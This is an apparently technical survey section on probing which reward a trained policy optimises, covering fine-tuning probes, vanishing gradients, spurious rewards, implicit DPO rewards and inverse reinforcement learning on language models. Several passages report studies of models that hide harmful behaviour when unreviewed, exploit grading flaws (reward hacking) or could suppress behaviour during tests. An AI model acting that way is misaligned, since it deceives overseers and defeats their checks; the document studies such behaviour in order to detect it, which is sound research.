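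Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known dispositions. They trained three models to please the user, the grader or the developer's leadership, and on a test of short programming tasks each showed the largest gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. The average gap was 86 percentage points for a model that Redwood Research had trained to exploit flaws in its grading, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is good evidence that adaptation can reveal what a policy pursues, but the method only works on policies that can learn beliefs from text and act on them.

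Other experiments measure how quickly a model learns. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, come closest to the four-step procedure, but they use examples of a behaviour instead of a reward. They built five models that each misbehaved in one way, such as leaving out warnings about danger, but only when the instructions implied that nobody would review the answers. They then trained each model on 450 examples of its misbehaviour without those instructions, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. All five picked up the behaviour faster than control models that had never learned it.

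Kane and colleagues also trained every model on every behaviour. Four of the five models recovered their own hidden behaviour almost as fully as they would have if all their parameters had been trained, but not the other behaviours. The fifth behaviour, stopping partway through a task, was hard for all the models. Because some behaviours are harder for any model to learn, in much of the work the researchers divide each score by the score after unrestricted training. The equivalent for a reward is to divide it by the gain available.

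Rapid change is evidence for the hypothesis in these experiments but evidence against it in the fine-tuning probe, because the training takes place in different situations. The probe assumes that the policy already pursues its reward wherever the investigator trains it. Kane and colleagues trained models in situations where they had learned to behave well, so the hidden behaviour was absent and could return. An investigator who applied the probe to such a model, with a reward for the hidden behaviour, might see it change quickly and reject the right explanation. Before interpreting any change, the investigator therefore has to consider whether the policy might be suppressing the behaviour during the test.

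The result also depends on how many parameters the training can change. Clymer, Juang and Field (2024), in *Poser*, had tried a similar comparison on 324 pairs of models. In each pair, one model always chose harmless actions and the other chose harmful ones when it was unlikely to be caught. They trained both to choose harmful actions and guessed that the faster learner was the one with the hidden tendency. They were right for 90% of the pairs when they trained a small add-on to one layer, but for only 63% when they trained all the weights (chance is 50%). Kane and colleagues likewise found that the difference disappears if too many parameters can change, and that nothing is learnt if too few can. They didn't establish how often their method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour.

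Resistance to training is harder to interpret. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, saved language models at three points during fine-tuning and collected each version's answers. They then trained later versions on earlier versions' answers, and earlier versions on later versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by less than 0.001. They conclude that models resist moving away from what they learned in their original training. However, the losses come from different sets of answers, so the earlier answers may just have been easier to predict.

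Ji and colleagues explain the resistance by the amount of data. Their theory predicts that further training disturbs what a model learned from a large dataset less than what it learned from a small one, and a model's original training data is far larger than the data for later fine-tuning. A behaviour could therefore resist change because the model saw many examples of it, whatever goal it serves. They also found that the more a model had been fine-tuned towards a desired behaviour, the faster it lost that behaviour when trained on a small amount of opposing data. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses the same account, in which a model that has moved further from its original training is pulled back towards it more strongly. Comparing how far two policies move under the same reward could therefore mislead an investigator, so it is safer to compare several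 rewards on one policy.

Two related papers could help extend the probe. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) searches for objectives that explain how a model's behaviour shifts between saved versions. This requires a record of the original training. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how many bits of information about a task a model stores during training, to distinguish latent abilities from new ones. A similar measure could replace distance in the probe, since training a policy on a reward it already optimises should teach it very little.

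## What else makes a policy move or stay put during further training?

In the fine-tuning probe, a small change in behaviour supports a candidate reward and a large change is evidence against it. But some policies barely change under any reward, and others change a lot under a reward that carries no information. Most of the evidence for this comes from language models, which researchers have trained on many kinds of reward, usually to improve the models rather than to find out what they optimise.

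### Policies that almost always do the same thing

A softmax policy that almost always takes one action has a tiny gradient, as in the earlier example of a policy that picks the rewarded action only 0.1% of the time. Suppose such a policy chooses between two actions with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, and takes the first with probability $p$. If $z$ is the difference between the two scores, the derivative of the return is

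$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=p(1-p)(r_1-r_2).$$

Swapping the two rewards changes the sign of the derivative but not its size. So a policy that takes the first action 99.9% of the time will hardly move whichever action the reward favours, and both rewards would pass a short probe.

With exact gradients, such a policy does escape in the end. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that softmax policies with a separate score for each action in each state eventually reach the best policy if training starts from every state often enough, but conjectures that the time this takes can grow exponentially with quantities such as the number of states. Even with a single state, a badly initialised policy spent about 8 million iterations near an inferior choice in a simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020).

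Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that a policy can also get stuck when its environment suddenly changes after training has converged. An investigator's probe is similar, because it gives a finished policy a new reward. Their remedy is a gradient estimator that uses noise in the rewards and errors in the estimated values to push the policy out of regions where it is stuck. In a probe, that push might also move a policy that is already optimal, so the investigator would first have to test the estimator on a policy with a known reward.

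The natural gradient removes the dependence on $p$ entirely. It divides the gradient by the Fisher information, which is $p(1-p)$ here, and leaves $r_1-r_2$. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation under the policy helps less, because the size of the gradient becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is still about 16 times smaller at $p=0.999$ than at $p=0.5$.

Neither correction helps if the rare action never occurs in the recordings. At $p=0.999$, a thousand samples will miss it 37% of the time, and about 3,000 are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If there are only a few actions, the investigator can make the policy take each one repeatedly, let it continue as usual afterwards, and compare the returns. If the rare action earns more, a policy that could have chosen it more often isn't optimal for the candidate reward, whether or not training changes the policy.

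A policy can also be stuck when its individual actions vary a lot. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) considers a model whose answers end in success, in a fallback such as declining to answer, or in an error. Success earns 1, a fallback earns $c$ (between 0 and 1), and an error earns nothing. If one of these outcomes has probability $p_o$, the gradient satisfies

$$\|\nabla_\theta J\|\le G(1-p_o),$$

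where $G$ limits how strongly the parameters can affect the log-probability of an outcome. A model that declines 99% of the time therefore has a gradient of at most $0.01\,G$, even if it never declines in the same words twice.

### Rewards that treat the policy's outputs alike

What matters in this example is that almost all the model's answers earn the same reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. For an input $x$, let $V(x;\theta)$ be the model's expected reward and $\sigma(x)$ the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If rewards lie between $-1$ and 1, then

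$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\|\ \le\ 6\,L\,\kappa(x;\theta)\,\sigma(x)^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the length of the output in tokens and $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the network's scores are to its parameters. The expected reward doesn't appear on the right. If all the outputs that the model is likely to produce are equally bad, the gradient is as small as if they were all perfect. The constant is large (600 times $\kappa$ for an output of 100 tokens), so the bound is more useful for showing that the gradient must vanish than for predicting its size.

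Razin and his co-authors then checked how often this happens in practice, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both small by today's standards. In three of the seven datasets in a text-generation benchmark, many inputs had rewards with a low average and almost no spread. The models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, and these continuations all scored about equally badly. On two of these datasets, the correlation between an input's initial spread and the change in its average reward was 0.48 and 0.46 under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 and 0.16 under supervised training on correct answers.

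Poor exploration could also explain that result, because a model can't learn from good answers it never produces. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the exact gradient. They first trained a network to spread its probability over several labels for each example. They then rewarded only one label per example, and for some examples the network had not learned to give that label. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training succeeded quickly. For a simplified linear model, they prove that the time needed grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$ under reinforcement learning but only as $\ln(1/\sigma)$ under supervised training. At $\sigma=0.01$, these are 10,000 and 4.6, up to constant factors.

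On one dataset of questions about stories, reinforcement learning with the default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10. Raising the learning rate, the sampling temperature or the bonus for randomness lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.08. Supervised training beforehand raised it to 0.54, and a supervised phase with only 40% of the steps and 1% of the labelled inputs reached 96% of that. Adding supervised training helps someone who wants a better model, but an investigator can't use it freely, because they would then be probing a different policy.

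Later, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to raise expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the reward to the power $-1/3$, so cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the minimum time about ten times longer. They also showed that two rewards can rank every pair of outputs identically and still train the same model at very different speeds, since one may barely separate the outputs that the model is likely to produce. Which reward trains faster can also depend on the starting model.

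In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on six learned or modified rewards, all on a common scale. The correlation between a reward's initial variance and its increase after one pass through the data was 0.98. The reward that increased most slowly was a version of the true reward that ranked all outputs correctly but kept their scores close together. So if an investigator trains on each candidate reward for the same number of steps, ranking the candidates by how far the policy moves may partly rank them by variance. The natural gradient could help in principle, but Razin and colleagues consider it impractical for large language models because it requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter.

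The problem has become more visible with recent training methods, many of which sample a group of answers to each question and reward each answer relative to the group's average. As *Goldilocks RL* (2026) explains, a group whose answers are all correct or all incorrect contributes nothing to training. If a model solves a question with probability $p$, this happens to a group of $n$ answers with probability $p^n+(1-p)^n$. With eight answers, that is under 1% at $p=0.5$ and 92% at $p=0.01$.

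Low variance always means a small gradient, but the gradient can also be small when the variance is high. In the running example, the reward with the correct weights $(0.7,\,0.3)$ has a standard deviation of 0.35 over the policy's actions, yet its gradient is zero, because the policy can only shift its mean and no shift would raise the expected reward. *MMR1* (2025) presents a theorem in which the expected improvement from a training step is at least proportional to the variance of the reward, but the example shows that this can't hold for every class of policies.

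The probe should test for this exception. If the reward varies a lot over the policy's own outputs and training still doesn't move the policy, training had a signal to use and found no improvement. If the reward hardly varies, the lack of movement proves little, and the investigator should also check the average reward. A low-variance reward near its known maximum is consistent with an optimal policy, while one near its minimum suggests that the policy is stuck. If the maximum is unknown, the investigator can write different outputs by hand and score them. If these score much higher than the policy's own outputs, and the policy could have learned to produce them, the policy isn't optimal for that reward.

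### Movement under a reward with no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found the opposite problem. They trained language models on mathematics questions with GRPO, which compares answers within a group, and replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with increasingly useless ones. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the MATH-500 test, where it initially scored 49.4%.

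| Reward | An answer earns 1 point if | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the true answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the original model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a majority answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

The random reward worked with other odds too, even when an answer had only a 0.1% chance of a point. When the chance was zero, every answer earned the same reward and the model didn't change.

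The results differed for other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved under every reward except the random one, while Llama and OLMo models usually stayed the same or got worse under the random and incorrect rewards. The gains also shrank on a 2025 competition whose questions appeared after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score there by between $-0.4$ and 4.5 points.

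A habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before the extra training explains part of the pattern. The model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way of running it. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python improved its score by 15 points, but the same sentence lowered one Llama model's score by 28.6 points. Training had therefore strengthened an existing habit, and whether this helped depended on the model.

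A random reward doesn't depend on the answer, so every policy earns the same on average and the exact gradient is zero. Training on it can still strengthen some behaviors, which Shao and colleagues attribute to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far each round of training can change a token's probability. Once the probability reaches a limit, clipping blocks pushes further in that direction but not pushes back. Suppose the limits are 20% above and below the token's starting probability. A token that starts at 85% can never reach its upper limit, which would be 102%, so only the lower limit affects it. Random pushes then no longer cancel, and on average they make an already likely token more likely.

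When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, in three different ways, the reliable gain disappeared. But runs without clipping varied greatly with the random seed, and some improved by chance. The researchers left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but they present clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 version.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues instead that Qwen had already seen the test questions and that random rewards helped it retrieve memorised answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 questions when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the network layers where this retrieval happens, but it assumes part of its conclusion by treating any question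 the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that neither explanation is sufficient. They derive a limit on the bias from clipping and conclude that the bias is too small to teach the model anything. They also report that random rewards improved Llama and QwQ models too. In their account, clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, which doesn't by itself make them better. They cite experiments by Oertell and others in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made models worse. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

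The starting score matters too. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, from the team behind the original experiments, reports that a meaningless prompt raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. A model this sensitive to its prompt could gain many points from a minor change in style. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses such effects to find out what models can already do, by training them on coin tosses. In one test with random tokens in place of the questions, the result depended on whether the instruction to solve a maths problem was still there.

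For the fine-tuning probe, the change in behaviour matters more than the cause of the higher scores. The use of code rose from 65% to over 90% under a reward for which every policy is optimal, even though a rise that large would look like strong evidence against a candidate reward. Some of the change in a policy trained on any candidate may therefore come from the training algorithm.

Even an unbiased algorithm moves a policy under a random reward, because noise accumulates. In the running example, with a step size of 0.1, ten actions per step and a random reward with the same spread as the correct one, each step adds about 0.001 to the average KL divergence, and nothing pulls the policy back. After 180 steps the divergence reaches 0.18, which is as far as training on the wrong weights $(1,\,0)$ moves a copy. Under the correct weights, it levels off at about 0.008. If a copy moves less under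 a candidate reward than under random rewards of the same spread, that is evidence that the candidate holds the policy in place, which a flat reward couldn't do.

### Effects of the training procedure

Optimisers such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. If the investigator copies these along with the policy, the first steps will continue in the direction of the original training whatever the new reward is. The usual setting keeps 90% of the average at each step, so the old average adds about nine steps' worth of movement in total. Each copy of the policy should start with a fresh optimiser, ideally with a learning rate that rises gradually, since Adam's first steps are large even when the gradient is small.

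A learning rate that is too high can drive a policy away from its own optimum. In the running example, each exact step on the correct reward multiplies the distance from 0.3 by $1-2\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the distance shrinks by a fifth. At $\alpha=1.1$ it changes sign and grows by a fifth, so an initial error of 0.01 becomes 0.38 after 20 steps. If the rate is too low, the policy doesn't move noticeably within the training budget, and in large networks rounding can make this worse. A weight of 0.01 stored in the 16-bit format bfloat16 stays the same if an update is smaller than about 0.00003. Adam with a learning rate of one millionth changes a weight by only about one millionth per step, so these updates are lost to rounding unless the program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights.

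An entropy bonus also rewards the policy for randomness. With a bonus of weight 0.2 and two actions whose rewards differ by 1, the best policy takes the better action 99.3% of the time, so a policy that originally learned to take it every time will become more random. If the reward were constant, the bonus alone would lead the policy to take each action 50% of the time. A KL penalty instead holds the policy near its starting point. If the original training settings are known, the probe should use the same entropy bonus.

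Some networks respond weakly to any reward because they have lost part of their ability to learn. This can happen after long training if many units output zero for every input, since no gradient passes through them. The investigator can't distinguish such a network from an optimal policy without also trying to teach it something else.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared language models' weights before and after reinforcement learning, using ten models and seven algorithms. Only 5% to 30% of the weights changed, and the rest stayed effectively the same. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar range, and finds that supervised training changes about 85% to 95% of the weights.

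The models improved substantially at their tasks, so these figures don't mean that behaviour changes little. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that training with different seeds, data and even algorithms changed many of the same weights, far more than expected by chance. If that also holds for different rewards, we would learn little about whether the policy already optimises a candidate reward by looking at which weights changed. This is another reason to measure movement in behaviour.

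The discussion of these effects has assumed that the policy is passive during training. This is the probe's basic assumption, and it fails if the policy recognises training and changes its behaviour in response.

### Controls

An investigator can detect most of these effects by running the probe on a few extra cases, using the same optimiser, settings and number of steps as for the candidates.

- With a constant reward, the policy shouldn't move. If it does, the cause lies in something other than the reward, such as an entropy bonus or leftover optimiser averages. Shao and colleagues ran this control when they set the chance of a point to zero.
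- A random reward shows how much movement comes from noise and from biases such as clipping. It should have the same spread as the candidate over the policy's own outputs, because a larger spread would produce more noise.
- The control with a reward that the policy certainly doesn't optimise works only if that reward varies over what the policy already does. Rewarding answers that contained the word "python", for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code from 65% to over 99% in 20 steps. The candidate with its sign reversed is also useful, because it has exactly the same spread. In the running example with ten actions per step, the reversed correct reward takes the average KL divergence above 0.2 within ten steps, while the correct one keeps it below 0.01. If the policy stays put under both the candidate and its reverse, the probe can't tell whether the candidate is right.
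- Repeating each run with several seeds separates noise from a consistent pull. Noise moves each copy in a different direction, so the investigator should average the copies' behaviour before comparing it with the original. With 16 copies in the running example, this reduces the part of the KL divergence due to noise by a factor of 16. Averaging won't remove the bias from clipping, which pushes all copies the same way, so the random reward remains necessary.
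- A policy with a known reward can do more than set a threshold for movement. The investigator can train one with the same kind of network on a problem small enough to compute the best policy, check that it comes close, and then run the probe with its own reward among the candidates. Repeating this for many such policies would show how often the probe rejects the right reward and how often it accepts a wrong one.

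## Can these methods be used on language models?

A language model is a policy that chooses tokens, and anyone who has its weights can compute its gradients, so GIRL and the fine-tuning probe both apply in principle. However, reinforcement learning on language models usually also penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before that stage of training. This penalty changes which rewards would leave a policy unchanged under further training.

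### The zero-gradient condition with a KL penalty

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ a complete answer, treated as a single decision. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much a change must increase the reward to outweigh the penalty. The penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text that the reward model can score accurately, and prevents the model from always producing the same high-scoring answer.

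Suppose the policy is free to set the probability of every answer separately. For a single prompt, the objective is then

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

At a stationary point, moving a little probability from one answer to another must not change this sum to first order. The derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$, which is $r(y)-\beta\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))-\beta$, must therefore be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

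$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+c(x).$$

The constant $c(x)$ can differ between prompts but not between answers to the same prompt, and the policy can't reveal it.

Without the penalty, a policy that gives every answer some probability and can adjust each probability freely would be stationary only if all answers to a prompt had the same reward. With the penalty, the zero-gradient condition determines the reward up to $c(x)$, as long as the investigator knows $\beta$ and the reference model. The objective also has a single peak, so minima and saddles are no longer a problem. If the reference model gives all answers equal probability, the formula is the single-decision case of Cao and colleagues' formula for entropy-regularised policies.

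For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, the trained model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and $\beta=0.1$. The difference between their rewards must be

$$0.1\,\Big(\log\frac{0.8}{0.5}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.5}\Big)=0.1\log 4\approx 0.139.$$

### Stopping early and dropping the penalty

The formula assumes that training ran until the policy stopped changing. If the developers stopped earlier, the true difference in reward was larger than the formula gives. For example, if the true difference were 0.3, full training would bring the probability of the first answer to about 95%. If training stopped at 80%, the formula would give 0.139, less than half the true value. A probe with the right settings would then reject the true reward, because training on it moves the policy from 80% towards 95%, and accept the wrong one, because training on it leaves the policy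 at 80%.

Early stopping can also change the order of the inferred rewards. Suppose the reference gives three answers probabilities of 1%, 49.5% and 49.5%, and their rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0. For a softmax policy with a separate score for each answer, the first exact gradient step raises the second answer's score about 33 times as much as the first's, because the first answer is so rare. If training stopped there, the formula would rank the second answer above the first.

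If the probe leaves out the KL penalty, training on even the true reward changes the policy. In the two-answer example, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the difference in scores is $0.8\times0.2\times0.139\approx0.022$, so training raises the first answer's probability. With a step size of 1, that probability reaches 90% after about 50 steps and continues towards 100%. Only rewards that score both answers equally leave it at 80%, so a probe without the penalty rejects the true reward and accepts only rewards that can't explain the policy's preference for the first answer.

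A penalty doesn't help if it is measured from the wrong model. Training normally measures it from the starting model, which in a probe is the trained policy rather than the original reference. The penalty then has no gradient at the start, and training on the true reward raises the first answer's probability from 80% to 94%. The investigator has to explicitly set the penalty to use the original reference model.

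Another weakness is that the formula fits every model exactly, so an investigator cannot tell from the fit whether the model was optimising anything. If the reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, any policy $\pi'$ scores $-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\|\pi)$ on the full objective, which is highest when $\pi'=\pi$. This is true even if someone produced $\pi$ by changing the reference model's weights at random.

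A real network also can't set every answer's probability separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token answers, far more than any network has parameters. Further training on many other rewards will therefore also leave the network unchanged.

### GIRL with a KL penalty

Restricting the rewards to a family makes it possible for the test to fail. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, $\omega^\top\phi$, and $k$ is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference, the zero-gradient condition becomes

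$$D\omega-\beta k=0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad D\,\frac{\omega}{\beta}=k.$$

In the example, if a single feature scores the first answer 1 and the second 0, its policy gradient is 0.16 and $k$ is 0.222, so $\omega/\beta=1.39$. Multiplying by $\beta=0.1$ gives 0.139 again.

Setting all the weights to zero is no longer a solution, because the gradient of the penalty remains. The investigator can therefore drop the simplex constraint, which allows negative weights, and fit the weights by ordinary least squares. If $\beta$ is unknown, only the overall scale of the weights is undetermined.

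The investigator can also infer the reward without policy gradients by sampling several answers to each prompt, computing $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for each, and regressing it on the reward features with a separate constant for every prompt. This requires only the answers' probabilities under both models, but it assumes that each probability can be set freely, whereas the gradient version checks only changes that the network can make. Both versions follow from the formula above, and neither seems to have a published test.

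### How well do implicit rewards generalise?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the formula to train language models on human choices between pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. The usual approach first fits a reward model, assuming that people prefer answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. This probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so $c(x)$ cancels. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), Rafailov and colleagues replace each reward with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, called the policy's implicit reward, and fit the policy directly to the human choices. In the two-answer example, the implicit reward predicts that people would choose the first answer 53.5% of the time.

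DPO is a good place to test rewards read from a model's probabilities, because the developers know $\beta$ and the reference model. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared these rewards with those from explicit reward models, which have an extra output layer that turns the network's internal representation of an answer into a score. They trained both kinds of model from the same six language models on the same data, and measured how often each preferred the better of two answers, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

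| Training data | Test answers | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but equally well or better when the subject changed. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were always right, while the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

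Razin and colleagues attribute this to how training changes probabilities. Making one phrasing more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely, which lowers the second phrasing's implicit reward. An explicit reward model scores the internal representation, which is similar for both phrasings. An investigator who inferred the reward from these models' probabilities would conclude that they favoured particular words, although the training data rewarded agreement.

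An implicit reward can also reflect knowledge that the model doesn't use in its answers. In another experiment, a billion-parameter model learned to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one 99.3% of the time, but the model never produced a correct route itself. This can happen because the implicit reward depends on how much an answer's probability has changed relative to the reference model, and an answer can become many times more likely but still be extremely rare. A fine-tuning probe that samples the model's own answers would be unlikely to detect such a preference.

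*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) also reports that implicit reward models are less accurate than explicit ones, even on the kind of data they were trained on. In *RMGAP* (2026), a test of reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of a DPO-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right for 55.4% of pairs, compared with 70.0% for the explicit reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The two models had different training data, so this comparison is less controlled than the one by Razin and colleagues.

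All these tests measure agreement with correct or preferred answers. Low accuracy may mean that the policy learned something other than what its developers wanted, in which case the implicit reward could still describe the policy correctly.

### Practical obstacles

Outside such experiments, the investigator may not know $\beta$ or the reference model. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies every reward difference by the same factor, which doesn't affect their order. A wrong reference is more serious because it can change the order. If the reference in the two-answer example had given the answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the reward difference would be $-0.081$ instead of $0.139$, and the second answer would have the higher reward. If training used no KL penalty, $\beta$ is zero and the formula doesn't apply, so the investigator has to use the plain zero-gradient condition.

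When Rafailov and colleagues don't have the original reference model for DPO, they train a substitute on the preferred answers. This gives DPO a reasonable starting point, but an investigator who did the same would only be guessing at the model the developers used.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, trained a language model on example answers and deliberately used an unusual reference, a copy of the model saved halfway through the training. The log-ratio then measures what the model learned in the second half. In one illustration, they changed a factor of 1.2 in a correct arithmetic solution to 2.2, and the wrong digit received a low reward. Further training with this reward improved the models in their experiments. But with the original model as the reference, the same final model would generally give a different reward.

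Developers usually train a model in several stages, which makes the reference harder to choose. Suppose two stages with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ each run to convergence, and each uses the model from the previous stage as its reference. Adding the log-ratios for the two stages gives

$$\log\frac{\pi_2(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}=\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1}+\frac{r_2(x,y)}{\beta_2}+\text{constant}.$$

An investigator who has only the first and last models can recover this sum, but not the separate rewards. The stage with the smaller $\beta$ has more weight in the sum. If the first stage has $\beta_1=0.1$ and favours an answer by 0.1, it contributes 1. If the second has $\beta_2=0.01$ and disfavours the same answer by 0.02, it contributes $-2$. The total is $-1$, so the answer will appear to be disfavoured, although the first stage's preference for it was five times as large as the second's preference against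 it.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, may count as one of these stages. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue that it also learns an implicit reward, although their derivation relies on a particular way of measuring the mismatch between the model and the examples. They also note that the KL term is constant during ordinary supervised training and so doesn't restrain the model. The investigator therefore couldn't get the $\beta$ for that stage from the training settings.

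Storing the gradients of a large model also takes a lot of memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters, one gradient takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so the gradients for ten reward features take 160 gigabytes. The least-squares problem itself is tiny, because it requires only the inner products of the gradients with one another and with $k$. Noise in the gradients is a more serious obstacle, especially when the model's answers to a prompt all earn nearly the same reward. Σ-GIRL's covariance matrix, which describes this noise, would be far too large to store. Computing gradients for only a small set of added parameters would take less memory, but it would test fewer ways the model could change.

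Finally, computing gradients requires the model's weights. An outsider might be able to run the fine-tuning probe through a company's training interface, but only if the interface accepts a custom reward and a penalty for moving away from the original reference model. An interface that accepts only example answers isn't enough. The regression on log-ratios doesn't need the weights, but it needs the probability of each answer under both models.

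### Recovering rewards from sampled answers

Researchers have mostly used trained language models' answers to recover their rewards. In an early attempt, *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, produce less toxic text. They then fitted a linear score to the network's internal representation of each text. They used a maximum-margin method, which looks for the reward that scores the trained model's non-toxic outputs above the original model's toxic outputs by the widest margin.

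The recovered rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.2% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.5% for the larger one, although the abstract gives a figure of up to 85%. Joselowitz and colleagues also trained new models on the recovered rewards. On one set of prompts, the original small model had a 12.4% probability of producing toxic text. Training on the true reward lowered this to 6.7%, and training on the recovered reward to 6.2%. For the larger model, the probability fell from 23.7% to 22.2% with the true reward and 22.3% with the recovered one.

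These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the method compares outputs that the researchers had already sorted by toxicity. A reward fitted to that contrast would probably detect toxicity even if the trained model were optimising for something else. The model's outputs did have some effect, because the reward inferred from a badly trained small model was only 50% accurate. The researchers also found many different rewards that fitted about equally well. They saved 60 during one run and show eight that classified sentences similarly well but differed in how strongly they rewarded non-toxic text or penalised toxic text.

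In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) take one answer to each prompt from the trained model and four from the original, without sorting them in advance, then train a separate network to pick out the trained model's answer. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the best score for this task is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt. Their method therefore estimates the same quantity as the formula, using only samples from the two models.

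One paper tested a reward-recovery method on Llama-2-7B, trained with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. The paper's introduction gives a figure of at least 0.89 in every case, which doesn't match its results. New models were then trained on the recovered rewards. A GPT-4 judge preferred their answers to the original models' answers in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

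Beigi and colleagues use the recovered reward to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in how it is scored, for example by padding its answers. They split the reward into contributions from many features of the text and look for features that contribute more than usual in known examples of hacking. The detector ranked a random hacked answer above a random normal one 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 58% to 79% for simpler methods. It requires roughly 100 to 500 known examples, so it is less useful for kinds of hacking nobody has noticed yet. The experiments also used the correct original model for comparison. With the wrong one, the recovered reward would have the same errors as the formula.

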